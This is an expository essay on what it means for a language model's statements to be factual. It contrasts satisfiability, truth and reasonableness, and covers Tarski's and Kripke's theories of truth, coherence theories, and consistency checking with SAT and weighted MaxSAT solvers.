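# Truth, satisfiability and reasonableness as standards of fact for large language models

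## Satisfiable, true and reasonable statements

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them factual questions about medicine, law, history and arithmetic. Researchers and companies call a model more or less factual depending on its answers, but they use "factual" in several senses and seldom say which one they mean.

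Safety researchers usually use "truthfulness" to mean agreement with the world. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests for language models, defines it as the alignment of statements with real-world facts. Linguists use "factuality" to describe whether a speaker presents something as a fact, a possibility or an imagined situation. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) labelled almost 5,000 sentences partly on this basis in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*. A published factuality score for a language model normally measures how far its answers agree with a ground truth, meaning the answers that the test treats as correct. A model can score well on factuality and poorly on honesty. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which rates language models for use by Dutch-speaking governments, GPT-5 had the highest factuality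 score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty.

Logic and everyday practice offer three notions that could serve as the standard.

A statement is satisfiable when at least one interpretation makes it true. An interpretation assigns objects, properties and truth values to the symbols of a language. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is satisfiable because it is true if the name "Sydney" stands for Canberra. "17 is prime and 17 is not prime" is unsatisfiable because no interpretation of "17" and "prime" makes it true.

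A statement is true when things are as it describes them, even if nobody knows or can show that they are. In an example from *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a coin and never looks at it, but it may still be true that the coin landed heads. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth exactly for formal languages, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, ordinary truth requires beyond things being as the statement describes them.

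A claim is reasonable when the available evidence supports it well enough for the purpose at hand, whether or not it is true. Given the same forecast, "It will stay dry today" may be reasonable for someone choosing a coat but unreasonable for someone about to take the roof off a house.

These notions come apart in ordinary cases:

| Statement and circumstances | Satisfiable | True | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
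| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", from someone with an atlas open at the right page | yes | no | no |
| "There is a barn over there", from a driver who is looking at a painted barn front | yes | no | yes |
| "The coin will land tails", from someone who is sure of it for no reason, before it lands tails | yes | yes | no |
| "17 is prime", from someone who has tried the divisors | yes | yes | yes |

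The barn and the coin are standard examples in the theory of knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a county whose roads run past many fake barn fronts, which look exactly like barns from a car. Henry, driving through, has no reason to suspect a trick, so his beliefs about barns are justified even though most of them are false. William's belief in the coin case is true but unjustified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lucky guess of this kind is not knowledge.

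Every true statement is satisfiable, because the actual meanings of its words are one of the possible interpretations. But a satisfiable statement may be false, so satisfiability alone is a very weak standard. Reasonableness also depends on who is speaking. Henry's claim would be unreasonable if it came from the carpenter who built the barn fronts, even though the sentence and the landscape would be the same.

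A language model's answers can fall short of all three standards at once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and instructed it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are false, because his birthday is in autumn. Each answer is satisfiable on its own, but no two of them can be true together. The variation between attempts also suggests that little supported any of the answers.

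Five sentences cover most of the difficulties that a standard of fact has to deal with:

- "17 is prime." This is the easiest, since anyone can prove it by checking that neither 2 nor 3 divides 17.
- "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Official records settle it, though only for a given date: until 1927 the federal parliament sat in Melbourne.
- "France is hexagonal." This example of the philosopher J. L. Austin's is hard because it will do for a schoolroom sketch and not for a surveyor.
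- "Stress causes stomach ulcers." Doctors long accepted it, and then in the 1980s researchers traced many ulcers to a bacterium, so what was reasonable to believe changed while the causes of ulcers did not.
- "Raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment." Economists still disagree about it, and the sentence leaves out how large a rise, where, and over what period.

### How a language model comes to state something

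Developers first pretrain a language model by collecting a very large body of text and adjusting the numbers inside the model so that it predicts each token from the tokens before it. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to minimize the sum of $-\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over the text, where $x_i$ is the token that comes next and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Each term is near zero when the model gives $x_i$ a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks.

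Suppose that nine in ten documents containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and the rest with "Sydney", and that nothing earlier in the documents helps predict which city follows. The prediction with the lowest average loss is then 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Sydney", with a loss of about 0.33 (in natural logarithms). A language model that gave "Canberra" 0.99 would be closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss would be higher, about 0.47. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the documents, including their errors, and gives it no information about Canberra beyond what people wrote.

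This works fairly well because people write down many truths and repeat the important ones. As Kalai and colleagues point out, language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they are more likely to get the birthday of a person with a single obituary wrong. *PretrainRL* likewise treats the uneven frequency of facts in the training text as a main source of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a language model presents with confidence. The text also contains popular errors, which language models repeat. Kalai and colleagues also prove that models would still make some errors even if the training text had none.

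After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers score whole answers and adjust the language model towards answers with higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second system (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the score, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes. The score reflects an outside check only if raters look things up, which the procedure doesn't require. Raters who go by impression reward whatever sounds right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model reproduces this preference. Even so, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Both findings are plausible, since raters can correct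 a myth they recognise but can do little about an obscure date they have never heard of.

For mathematics and programming, developers can use a stricter score. The training program gives 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, or it runs the language model's code and checks whether the code passes its tests. A computer can calculate that 17 is prime, but it can only compare "Canberra" with a stored answer, so that check is only as good as the stored answer's source. Many tasks have no single right answer to store, so *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces the exact check with a learned judge, which brings back the risk that the judge is wrong.

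Some developers score longer answers by checking their claims against documents that a search program retrieves. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two rewards of this type. One includes extra credit for detail and relevance, because otherwise a language model could score well by writing very little. Counting only falsehoods has the same weakness, because an empty answer contains none.

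Right-or-wrong scoring has the opposite fault, because it rewards lucky guesses. If a correct birthday earns one point and both "I don't know" and a wrong date earn zero, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the honest answer gets. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why confident errors survive post-training. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation, arguing that a language model only ever computes the next token, so it can only guess, and changing the reward affects only the style. But training can make a language model more likely to say "I don't know" after questions it tends to get wrong, even though the same computation produces both that answer and a date. For the person asking, this changes the substance of the answer as well as its style.

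Lastly, many current systems can search the web, query a database or run a program before they reply. They add the results to the language model's input, so the answer can draw on more recent and more specific information than the training text contains. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports results for a very small language model, with under a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Training it to use a search tool raised its average rate of exact matches with reference answers from 0.092 to between 0.271 and 0.307 across seven sets of questions, six of which were not used in training. These figures measure agreement with stored answers, and they do not separate the effect of training from that of search. Larger systems do far better, but on the same kind of check. A search tool supplies more documents, which a reply can still misreport.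 The tools with the most direct connection to the world are those that compute or measure something, such as a calculator, a program that runs code, or a live reading from an instrument.

### Sentence, proposition, belief, assertion, evidence

A sentence is a grammatical string of words, and a proposition is something true or false that a person can believe or doubt. *Propositions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with an example. Smith looks out of a window in London and correctly believes that it is raining. Ramirez wakes in Madrid and, going by yesterday's forecast, wrongly believes that it is raining. They would express their beliefs with the same sentence, but the propositions they believe must differ, because one is true and the other is false.

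Graders of language models often face this problem. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, cites an earlier finding that about 16.5 per cent of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of real questions, have answers that depend on when or where they are asked. Feng's own data concern Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, whose income limits vary by state. Asked for the limit for parents in Oklahoma in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 41 per cent. That was wrong, but it was the current figure for Iowa and had been Oklahoma's in 2018. A grader has to specify the place, the date and the legal definition before judging "the limit is 41 per cent", because without them the sentence does not express a single proposition.

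To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Philosophers usually mean outright belief by "belief", which is closer to a commitment than to a high estimate of probability. A language model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 as the next word, but whether anything inside the model counts as a belief is disputed.

Assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. The logician Gottlob Frege separated this act from the content asserted, and *Assertion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates his point with conditionals. Someone who says "If stress causes stomach ulcers, a holiday may help" has not asserted that stress causes ulcers. A fact-checking program that split the sentence and marked the first half false would be marking a claim nobody made. It would make the same mistake if it marked a villain's lines false in a story that a user had asked a chatbot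 to write.

Evidence gives someone a reason to believe a proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "evidence" and "reason to believe" as near synonyms. *Evidence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that in science evidence confirms or refutes theories. When a person believes something, one can often ask what the evidence was, but a language model's answer may not show where it came from. Feng proves that when two documented rules give the same figure, no method that uses only the question, the answer and the list of rules can tell which rule the answer came from. So a grader may be able to establish that an answer is true but not that it was reasonable.

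The word "model" has an unrelated meaning in logic. *Model Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a model of a sentence is an interpretation that makes the sentence true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is therefore true in any logician's model of it, whereas a language model is software that may produce the sentence or its denial. Logicians also call their kind of model an "interpretation", which avoids the confusion.

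## How logic defines truth

Alfred Tarski published his definition of truth in Polish in 1933 and restated it for philosophers in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* in 1944. He wanted the definition to fit Aristotle's idea that people speak truly when they describe things as they are. He thought the usual modern version, that a true sentence agrees with reality, was too imprecise to count as a definition (Tarski, 1944).

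Tarski defined truth for one language at a time, because the same string of words may be true in one language and meaningless in another. He called the language under study the object language. The definition is written in a second language, the metalanguage. The metalanguage must contain every sentence of the object language or a translation of it, a name for each of those sentences, and some logic and set theory. English can serve as the metalanguage for a very small formal language.

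### A language about three cities

Suppose the object language has three names, c, s and m, for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and one predicate, K, for "is the capital of Australia". It also has variables (x, y and so on) and the words "not", "and" and "every". K followed by a name or a variable is a formula. You can make a longer formula by writing "not" before a formula, "and" between two formulas, or "every x" before a formula. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, meaning that an "every" governs each variable in it. K(c) is a sentence, but K(x) is not, because it is like "it is the capital of Australia" when "it" stands for nothing in particular.

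Whether "K(c) and K(s)" is true depends only on whether K(c) and K(s) are true. But "every x K(x)" contains no shorter sentence, only K(x), which is neither true nor false. Tarski therefore defined a different notion first, which he called satisfaction. An assignment gives each variable an object, in this case one of the three cities, and it either satisfies a formula or does not. Adapted to the three cities, the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* are these:

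- An assignment satisfies K(x) if and only if the city it gives to x is the capital of Australia. It satisfies K(c) if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia, and likewise for Sydney and Melbourne with s and m.
- It satisfies "not F" if and only if it does not satisfy F.
- It satisfies "F and G" if and only if it satisfies F and also satisfies G.
- It satisfies "every x F" if and only if F is satisfied no matter which city x gets, while the other variables keep the cities they have.

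A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it, and false otherwise.

The language has no word for "some", but "not every x not K(x)" does the same job, since it amounts to "at least one of these cities is the capital". With x as the only variable there are three assignments to consider:

| Formula | x is Canberra | x is Sydney | x is Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(x) | satisfies | does not | does not |
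| not K(x) | does not | satisfies | satisfies |
| every x not K(x) | does not | does not | does not |
| not every x not K(x) | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |

In the third row no assignment satisfies the formula, because "not K(x)" fails when x is Canberra. The last row reverses these results, so every assignment satisfies its sentence, and the sentence is true. Results can vary along a row only when the formula has a free variable. A sentence has none, so either every assignment satisfies it or none does, which is why Tarski could define truth as satisfaction by all assignments.

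A language this small doesn't strictly need the extra step. Every city in it has a name, so we could define "every x K(x)" as true if K(c), K(s) and K(m) are all true. That definition fails for the real numbers, because there are more of them than any ordinary language has names.

The rules are still formally defective as a definition, because each explains "satisfies" for a long formula by using "satisfies" for shorter ones. In a standard repair described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians prove that exactly one relation between assignments and formulas obeys all the rules, and they define satisfaction as that relation. This requires talking about relations as well as objects such as cities or numbers, which may be impossible in the object language.

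### Convention T

Tarski also needed a test of whether a definition of truth was correct. His example was the sentence "snow is white":

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

In the equivalence "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the quotation marks on the left form a name for the sentence, while the right-hand side uses the sentence to describe snow. Philosophers call such an equivalence a T-sentence. Under Tarski's test, Convention T, a definition of truth is adequate if it implies every T-sentence for the object language. Each T-sentence is a partial definition, since it explains what it is for one sentence to be true. A language usually has infinitely many sentences, so the definition has to imply infinitely many T-sentences.

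The definition for the three cities passes. By the definition of truth, K(c) is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it, and by the first rule, an assignment satisfies it if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia. So K(c) is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia. The same steps show that K(s) is true if and only if Sydney is the capital, even though it isn't. These derivations require no knowledge of Australia, so someone who understands the definition still needs an atlas to learn which sentences are true.

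For a few languages, including a formal language about the real numbers, Tarski found methods that both define truth and compute which sentences are true. In general, though, a definition of truth does not provide a way to compute which sentences are true.

Tarski pointed out that any two definitions of truth that pass the test apply to the same sentences, because both make each sentence true under the same condition. He did not claim that his was the only right conception of truth, and wrote that he would not mind calling it "frue" if a congress of theorists voted to reserve "true" for another notion.

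### Truth under an interpretation

Nearly all the languages in Tarski's 1933 paper had fixed meanings, as the three-city language does. In 1956 he and Robert Vaught published a version of the truth definition for languages whose names and predicates can mean different things in different interpretations. If K means "has hosted the Summer Olympics" instead of "is the capital of Australia", K(s) and K(m) become true and K(c) becomes false, but the rules for "not", "and" and "every" stay the same.

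The 1956 definition therefore specifies when a sentence is true under a given interpretation. A sentence that is true under at least one interpretation is satisfiable, but it is true outright only if it is true under the intended interpretation, in which "Canberra" stands for Canberra and "capital" means capital. The definition applies equally to every interpretation and gives no reason to prefer that one. The way people use the words determines which interpretation is intended.

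Tarski observed this difference in his 1933 paper. Where he let the range of objects vary, he called sentences "correct" in a given range, and he kept "true" for the case in which the range was all individuals. Historians still disagree about whether the paper already contains the later notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Alfred Tarski*, Wilfrid Hodges holds that it does not, and Mario Gómez-Torrente has criticised that claim.

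### The undefinability theorem

The ancient liar paradox is the obstacle to defining truth for a language in that same language. The paradox arises from sentences such as "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Tarski traced the contradiction to two assumptions. The first is that the language is "semantically closed", his term for a language that contains names for its own sentences and a word "true" that obeys all the T-sentences. The second is that ordinary logic holds. He gave up closed languages and hardly considered giving up the logic. Some later philosophers instead gave up ordinary logic and accepted that certain sentences are both true and false, a position that Graham Priest and Richard Routley named dialetheism (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, *Notes to Liar Paradox*, 2026).

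For formal languages the paradox becomes a theorem. Take a language in which every sentence is either true or false, and in which one can express "not" and elementary arithmetic. Following a method of Kurt Gödel's, give every formula a number, and write $\ulcorner A \urcorner$ for the number of $A$. Claims about formulas then become claims about numbers, so one can state them in the language. The theorem is that no formula $\text{True}(x)$ of the language is such that, for every sentence $A$ of the language,

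$$\text{True}(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \leftrightarrow A$$

holds. The arrow means "if and only if".

The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a self-referring sentence. For any formula $B(x)$, the lemma gives a sentence $D$ for which $D \leftrightarrow B(\ulcorner D \urcorner)$ holds. To find $D$, let $d$ be the operation that takes the number of a formula $F(x)$, substitutes that number for $x$ in the formula, and gives the number of the resulting sentence. This is a calculation, so arithmetic can express it. Let $G(x)$ be the formula $B(d(x))$, and let $D$ be $G(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$, which is $B(d(\ulcorner G \urcorner))$. By the definition of $d$, $d(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$ is the number of $G(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$, and so the number of $D$. Therefore $D$ holds if and only if $B$ holds of the number of $D$.

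Now suppose that a formula $\text{True}(x)$ of the required kind exists. Applying the lemma to "not $\text{True}(x)$" gives a sentence $L$, the formal liar, with

$$L \leftrightarrow \neg\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner).$$

By supposition, $\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner) \leftrightarrow L$ also holds. Together they give

$$\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner) \leftrightarrow \neg\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner),$$

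which is impossible, so there is no such formula. The language itself is unharmed, since the contradiction refutes only the supposition that it had a truth predicate of its own.

The theorem also implies that truth in arithmetic differs from provability. A computer can check by calculation whether a list of formulas is a proof from given axioms of arithmetic, so "provable" is definable in arithmetic, while "true" is not. If the axioms prove only truths, it follows that some truths have no proof from them. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski presented this as a constructive use of the liar paradox. Some authors have since tried to use such results to prove that language models must make errors.

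The theorem rules out a formula that applies to all the true sentences of its own language and to no others, if the language has classical logic and enough arithmetic. Adding "true" as a new, undefined word doesn't help. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* explains that whatever set of sentences one chooses for the word to apply to, that set will differ from the set of sentences that are true once the word has that meaning.

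But the theorem doesn't prevent us from stating individual truths, such as "17 is prime" in arithmetic. It also allows self-reference. If someone gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", the sentence is meaningful, about itself, and true.

One can also define truth for arithmetic in set theory, which is richer. Defining truth for set theory takes a still richer language, and mathematicians usually give that definition informally in English. Set theory can, however, define truth for limited classes of its own sentences. Azriel Levy sorted formulas into classes of increasing complexity and showed that, for each class, some formula of set theory picks out exactly the true sentences in it. Every sentence of set theory is equivalent to one in some class, but no single formula defines truth for all the classes. The liar paradox doesn't arise within a class because the negation of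 a formula in the class may lie outside it.

### Kripke's theory

Tarski's approach leads to a series of languages, each with a truth predicate for the one before. English has just one word "true", and people use it without knowing what level they are on. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) illustrates the problem with the Watergate scandal. Suppose John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark. If a sentence can only concern the truth of sentences on lower levels, at most one of them can do so. Yet it is often easy to tell who is right. If Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's assertion is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's assertion is true.

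Kripke's solution was to let some sentences have no truth value. He began with a language in which "true" is undefined for every sentence. "Snow is white" still has a truth value, since it doesn't contain the word "true". At the next stage "true" applies to "snow is white", which gives a value to "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. For sentences with parts that may lack a value, he used rules from Stephen Kleene. "Not A" has no value if A has none, "A or B" is true if either part is, and "for every x, F" is false if any instance of F is false. Under these rules, a sentence that gains a value at one stage keeps it at every later stage.

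The process may need infinitely many stages, but it must eventually stop adding values, because otherwise it would run out of sentences. The stage where nothing more changes is the smallest fixed point. There, for every sentence A, "A is true" has the same value as A, or no value if A has none. The language therefore contains its own truth predicate. This is compatible with Tarski's theorem because the theorem assumes that every sentence is true or false.

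Kripke called the sentences that gain a value in this way grounded. The liar and "This sentence is true" are both ungrounded. One could start by assuming that "This sentence is true" is true, or that it is false, and reach a different fixed point without contradiction. Kripke reserved the word "paradoxical" for sentences like the liar, which have no value in any fixed point.

A sentence can be paradoxical even if nothing in its wording shows it. Suppose Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Normally one could check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and his other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. Then both Jones's statement and Nixon's statement about Jones are paradoxical. No filter on vocabulary or grammar could catch such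 cases, because they depend on what other people have said.

Kripke acknowledged a limit to his theory. The liar sentence has no truth value at the fixed point, so it is not true. But one cannot truly assert this in the language itself, because "The liar is not true" has no value there either. One has to say it in a metalanguage. Kripke called this the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" and doubted that anyone could construct a universal language in which everything can be said.

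### Field's objection

The rule for K(c) mentions Canberra and the capital of Australia but contains no words such as "refers" or "applies". Tarski considered this a merit because he wanted to define truth without relying on unexplained notions of meaning. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, objected that Tarski had only replaced those notions with a list. Someone has to pair c with Canberra, s with Sydney and m with Melbourne before writing the rules. The definition lists these pairs but doesn't explain what makes them correct.

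Field compared this with valence, a number that chemists use to predict the proportions in which elements combine. A nineteenth-century chemist could have "defined" valence by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and so on. The list would have been accurate but explained nothing. Scientists explained valence early in the twentieth century by relating it to the structure of atoms. Field added that if such a list were enough, one could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch and her victims.

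Field preferred a definition that mentions reference openly: K(c) is true if and only if K applies to the object that c refers to. This explains the truth of a sentence by the reference of its parts, which Field considered Tarski's real achievement, and leaves reference to a separate theory. The definition also stays the same when someone invents a new name, whereas a list of what each name refers to needs a new entry. Field hoped that causal theories, which Kripke and others were developing, would help explain reference. On such a theory, people today refer to Cicero when they use the name "Cicero" partly because speakers have passed it down from those who knew him. Field did not think anyone expected causes alone to explain reference.

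One reply, which Field attributed to W. V. Quine, is that the T-sentences already make "true" clear enough, and that asking what connects words to things means asking for a position outside everything we believe about the world. Deflationists about truth say something similar. Field answered that the question comes from inside our beliefs. He argued that "gene" and "valence" were also clear before anyone explained them physically, and that, given the rest of science, it would be very surprising if the connection between words and things had no physical explanation.

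Donald Davidson defended Tarski's version when Field first presented his argument, at Princeton in 1970. According to *Alfred Tarski on Truth (Part One)*, a set of podcast notes, Davidson held that truth, reference and satisfaction make sense only as a group, so nobody should expect to define one of them in more basic terms. Quine and Davidson both deny that anyone has to give the explanation Field asks for, and neither shows that the list explains reference. The dispute matters little in mathematics, because a logician can stipulate what the symbols stand for. It matters more for a language model, because no one stipulates what "Canberra" stands for when the model produces it, and philosophers disagree about whether it stands for anything.

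### What a definition for English would need

Tarski thought the question of whether English is consistent has no exact meaning, because nobody has specified exactly which strings of words are English sentences, or which of those one may assert. English looks semantically closed, since people use the English word "true" of English sentences, and this seems to make it inconsistent. But Tarski would only guess that an exact language as close as possible to English would be inconsistent. He thought truth for everyday speech could be defined only approximately at best, by replacing the relevant part of the language with an exact language that differs from it as little as possible. Kripke's theory eases the worry about the word "true", but sentences without the word also present difficulties.

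The rules for "not" and "every" apply only to sentences with a fixed grammar. "All the patients did not recover" can mean that nobody recovered, "every x not R(x)", or that at least one patient did not, "not every x R(x)". If half the patients recovered, the sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second, so someone has to choose a reading before the rules can give a result.

Defining truth also requires fixing what words refer to. In Field's example, one speaker may use "John takes grass" to say that John Smith smokes marijuana, and another to say that John Jones steals turf. The predicate K in the three-city language either applies to a city or does not, but "France is hexagonal" needs a standard of precision before anyone can check its T-sentence against a map.

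Lastly, the context must be fixed, because "I am sick" is true when some people say it and false when others do. Field proposed applying "true" to particular uses of a sentence, so that someone who says "I am sick" speaks truly if "sick", as used on that occasion, applies to the speaker. Other sentences depend on context without containing a word like "I". "Raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment" leaves out details, and until someone fills them in, its T-sentence has no definite condition on the right-hand side. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" needs only a date, and "17 is prime" needs nothing, because mathematicians have already fixed what its words mean and it does not matter who says it or when.

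## Satisfiability and consistency compared with truth

A sentence is satisfiable if at least one interpretation makes it true, so a computer can test for satisfiability without any information about the world. This makes consistency an attractive check on language models.

Logicians use satisfiability to define validity and entailment. A sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation or, equivalently, if its negation is unsatisfiable. For example, "Canberra is the capital or Canberra is not the capital" is valid. A sentence A entails a sentence B if A and "not B" are unsatisfiable together, meaning that no interpretation makes A true and B false. The definition also works when A is a set of sentences.

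Propositional logic treats simple sentences as units, so an interpretation only has to make each of them true or false. The three sentences at the head of the table below have eight interpretations. Suppose someone adds these statements in order:

1. Sydney and Canberra are not both the capital.
2. If parliament sits in Canberra, then Canberra is the capital.
3. Parliament sits in Canberra.

| Sydney is the capital | Canberra is the capital | Parliament sits in Canberra | First statement to exclude this row |
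|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1 |
| true | true | false | 1 |
| true | false | true | 2 |
| true | false | false | 3 |
| false | true | true | none |
| false | true | false | 3 |
| false | false | true | 2 |
| false | false | false | 3 |

Six interpretations remain after the first statement, four after the second and one after the third. "Sydney is the capital" is false in the remaining interpretation, so adding it would leave none. The three statements therefore entail that Sydney is not the capital.

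### The cost of checking

The number of rows in a truth table doubles with each new simple sentence, so 300 simple sentences have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ interpretations. Programs called SAT solvers avoid listing the rows and can often solve far larger problems. But Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability in propositional logic is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether a given interpretation works, but no known method can always quickly find one that works or show that none exists. Such a method would also let us quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

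First-order logic, which adds names, predicates and "every", is harder still because its satisfiability problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every formula. A program can search for a contradiction and will eventually find one if the formula is unsatisfiable, but the search may never end if it is satisfiable.

Checking sentences two at a time takes less computation than checking them all together, but it misses some contradictions. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) gives the example of "The earth is flat", "The earth has a blue sky" and "Flat planets have red skies". Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

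Huntsman and colleagues also asked two early versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, a hundred times per pair. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave 0 to the pair "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat". The pair is consistent, because evolution on a flat planet is logically possible. GPT-3.5's explanation cited the scientific evidence against a flat earth, which shows that the second claim is false, not that it conflicts with the first. They found no such errors in the GPT-4 answers they checked.

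### Coherence as a definition of truth

An inconsistent set of statements contains at least one falsehood, but we cannot identify it by logic alone. A consistent set may also contain falsehoods. The first two statements above leave four rows of the table, and each row is a consistent account of Australia. At most one of these accounts is true, and checking consistency cannot show which one, if any.

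Some philosophers have defined truth by how beliefs fit together. On a coherence theory, a proposition is true because it coheres with some specified set of propositions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996). Consistency with the set is too weak a test, since "Sydney is the capital" and its negation are both consistent with "17 is prime". *The Coherence Theory of Truth* calls it more plausible that a proposition coheres with a set if members of the set entail it, strictly or in some looser sense.

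The best-known objection to the coherence theory of truth comes from Russell (1907), in an attack on Harold Joachim's book *The Nature of Truth*. William Stubbs, a historian and Bishop of Oxford who died in 1901, was not hanged. But "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" coheres with a set of propositions that includes a victim, a trial and an execution. A coherence theorist has to say that this is the wrong set, which seems to require appealing to what really happened to Stubbs, and so to a notion of truth other than coherence. In *What Is Truth?*, Russell makes the same point with a novelist who invents a past that fits everything we know. He adds that coherence presupposes the laws of logic, because two propositions cohere only if both can be true, and ruling out that both are true requires the law of contradiction.

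In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell describes the idealists he was attacking as holding that any set of propositions other than the whole truth is internally inconsistent, so there is only one coherent set to choose. This reply fails if "inconsistent" has its logical meaning, because the table contains a consistent row in which Sydney is the capital. The idealists therefore need a stronger notion of coherence and must explain how the gallows story violates it.

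Idealists also held that reality is something like a collection of beliefs, so that beliefs have nothing else to correspond to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usually leads to the view that truth comes in degrees. Joachim held that no single proposition is quite true, and that error lies in confidently believing otherwise. In a review of Joachim's book, Russell objected with the example of a murder trial. If a witness correctly swears that B is the killer, jurors who believe the witness without reservation are in error by Joachim's account, even though they are right about the killer.

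Later coherence theorists answered the Stubbs objection by specifying the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three proposals:

- James Young chooses the largest consistent set of propositions that people actually believe now.
- Hilary Putnam's version uses what people like us would believe at some limit of inquiry.
- Some idealists seem to choose what an omniscient being would believe.

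Young's version excludes the gallows story because nobody believes it. The Philosophers' Magazine gives a similar reply, that the story enters our thinking only as something imagined. This answers the objection about Stubbs, but it makes truth depend on what people happen to believe. "Stress causes stomach ulcers" would have been true while nearly everyone accepted it and become false when medical opinion changed, even though the causes of ulcers stayed the same. A coin that nobody ever looks at would have landed neither heads nor tails, since no one's beliefs entail either result. Coherence theorists who define truth by the beliefs people actually hold accept this, and give up the principle that every proposition is true or false.

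Putnam's version handles the ulcer case better if inquiry would eventually uncover the cause, but it may not help with the coin. An omniscient being would know how the coin landed, but "omniscient" means knowing all truths, so a version that appeals to such a being relies on the notion of truth it was supposed to explain.

Some historians think Russell's objection doesn't apply to the British idealists he was criticizing. Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that the idealists took truth to be identity with reality, and thought truth was coherent only because they thought reality was. They say that what philosophers now call the coherence theory owes much to Russell's 1907 paper. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* also criticizes philosophers for dismissing supposed coherence theorists too glibly. Even if the historians are right, the objection still applies to anyone who uses consistency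 alone as the standard for a language model. Russell did think coherence was an important test of truth once some truths are known.

### Repairing beliefs with weighted MaxSAT

A SAT solver can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but it does not determine which belief to give up. Weighted MaxSAT does this by treating some beliefs as hard constraints and giving each of the others a weight. The solver looks for an interpretation that satisfies every hard constraint and maximizes the total weight of the other beliefs that are true in it.

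Suppose the hard constraints are that there is only one capital and that parliament sits in the capital. A language model, asked separate questions, gives these confidences:

- Sydney is the capital: 0.6
- Canberra is the capital: 0.5
- Parliament sits in Canberra: 0.9

If Canberra is the capital, the second and third beliefs are true, for a total of 1.4. If Sydney is the capital, parliament sits there too, and only the first belief is true, for a total of 0.6. The solver chooses Canberra, correcting the language model, which had more confidence in Sydney.

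If the third belief is instead "Parliament sits in Sydney", also at 0.9, Sydney scores 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and Canberra scores 0.5. The solver then keeps the two false beliefs and removes the true one. This result and the earlier one are both consistent, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes the good repair from the bad one. The method helps when a language model's errors are scattered and conflict with its true beliefs, but it does harm when the errors support one another, as they may if they come from the same mistaken documents.

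The constraints can also be false. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague. A solver that required a country's parliament to sit in its capital would have to reject one of these two facts.

### BeliefBank and ConCoRD

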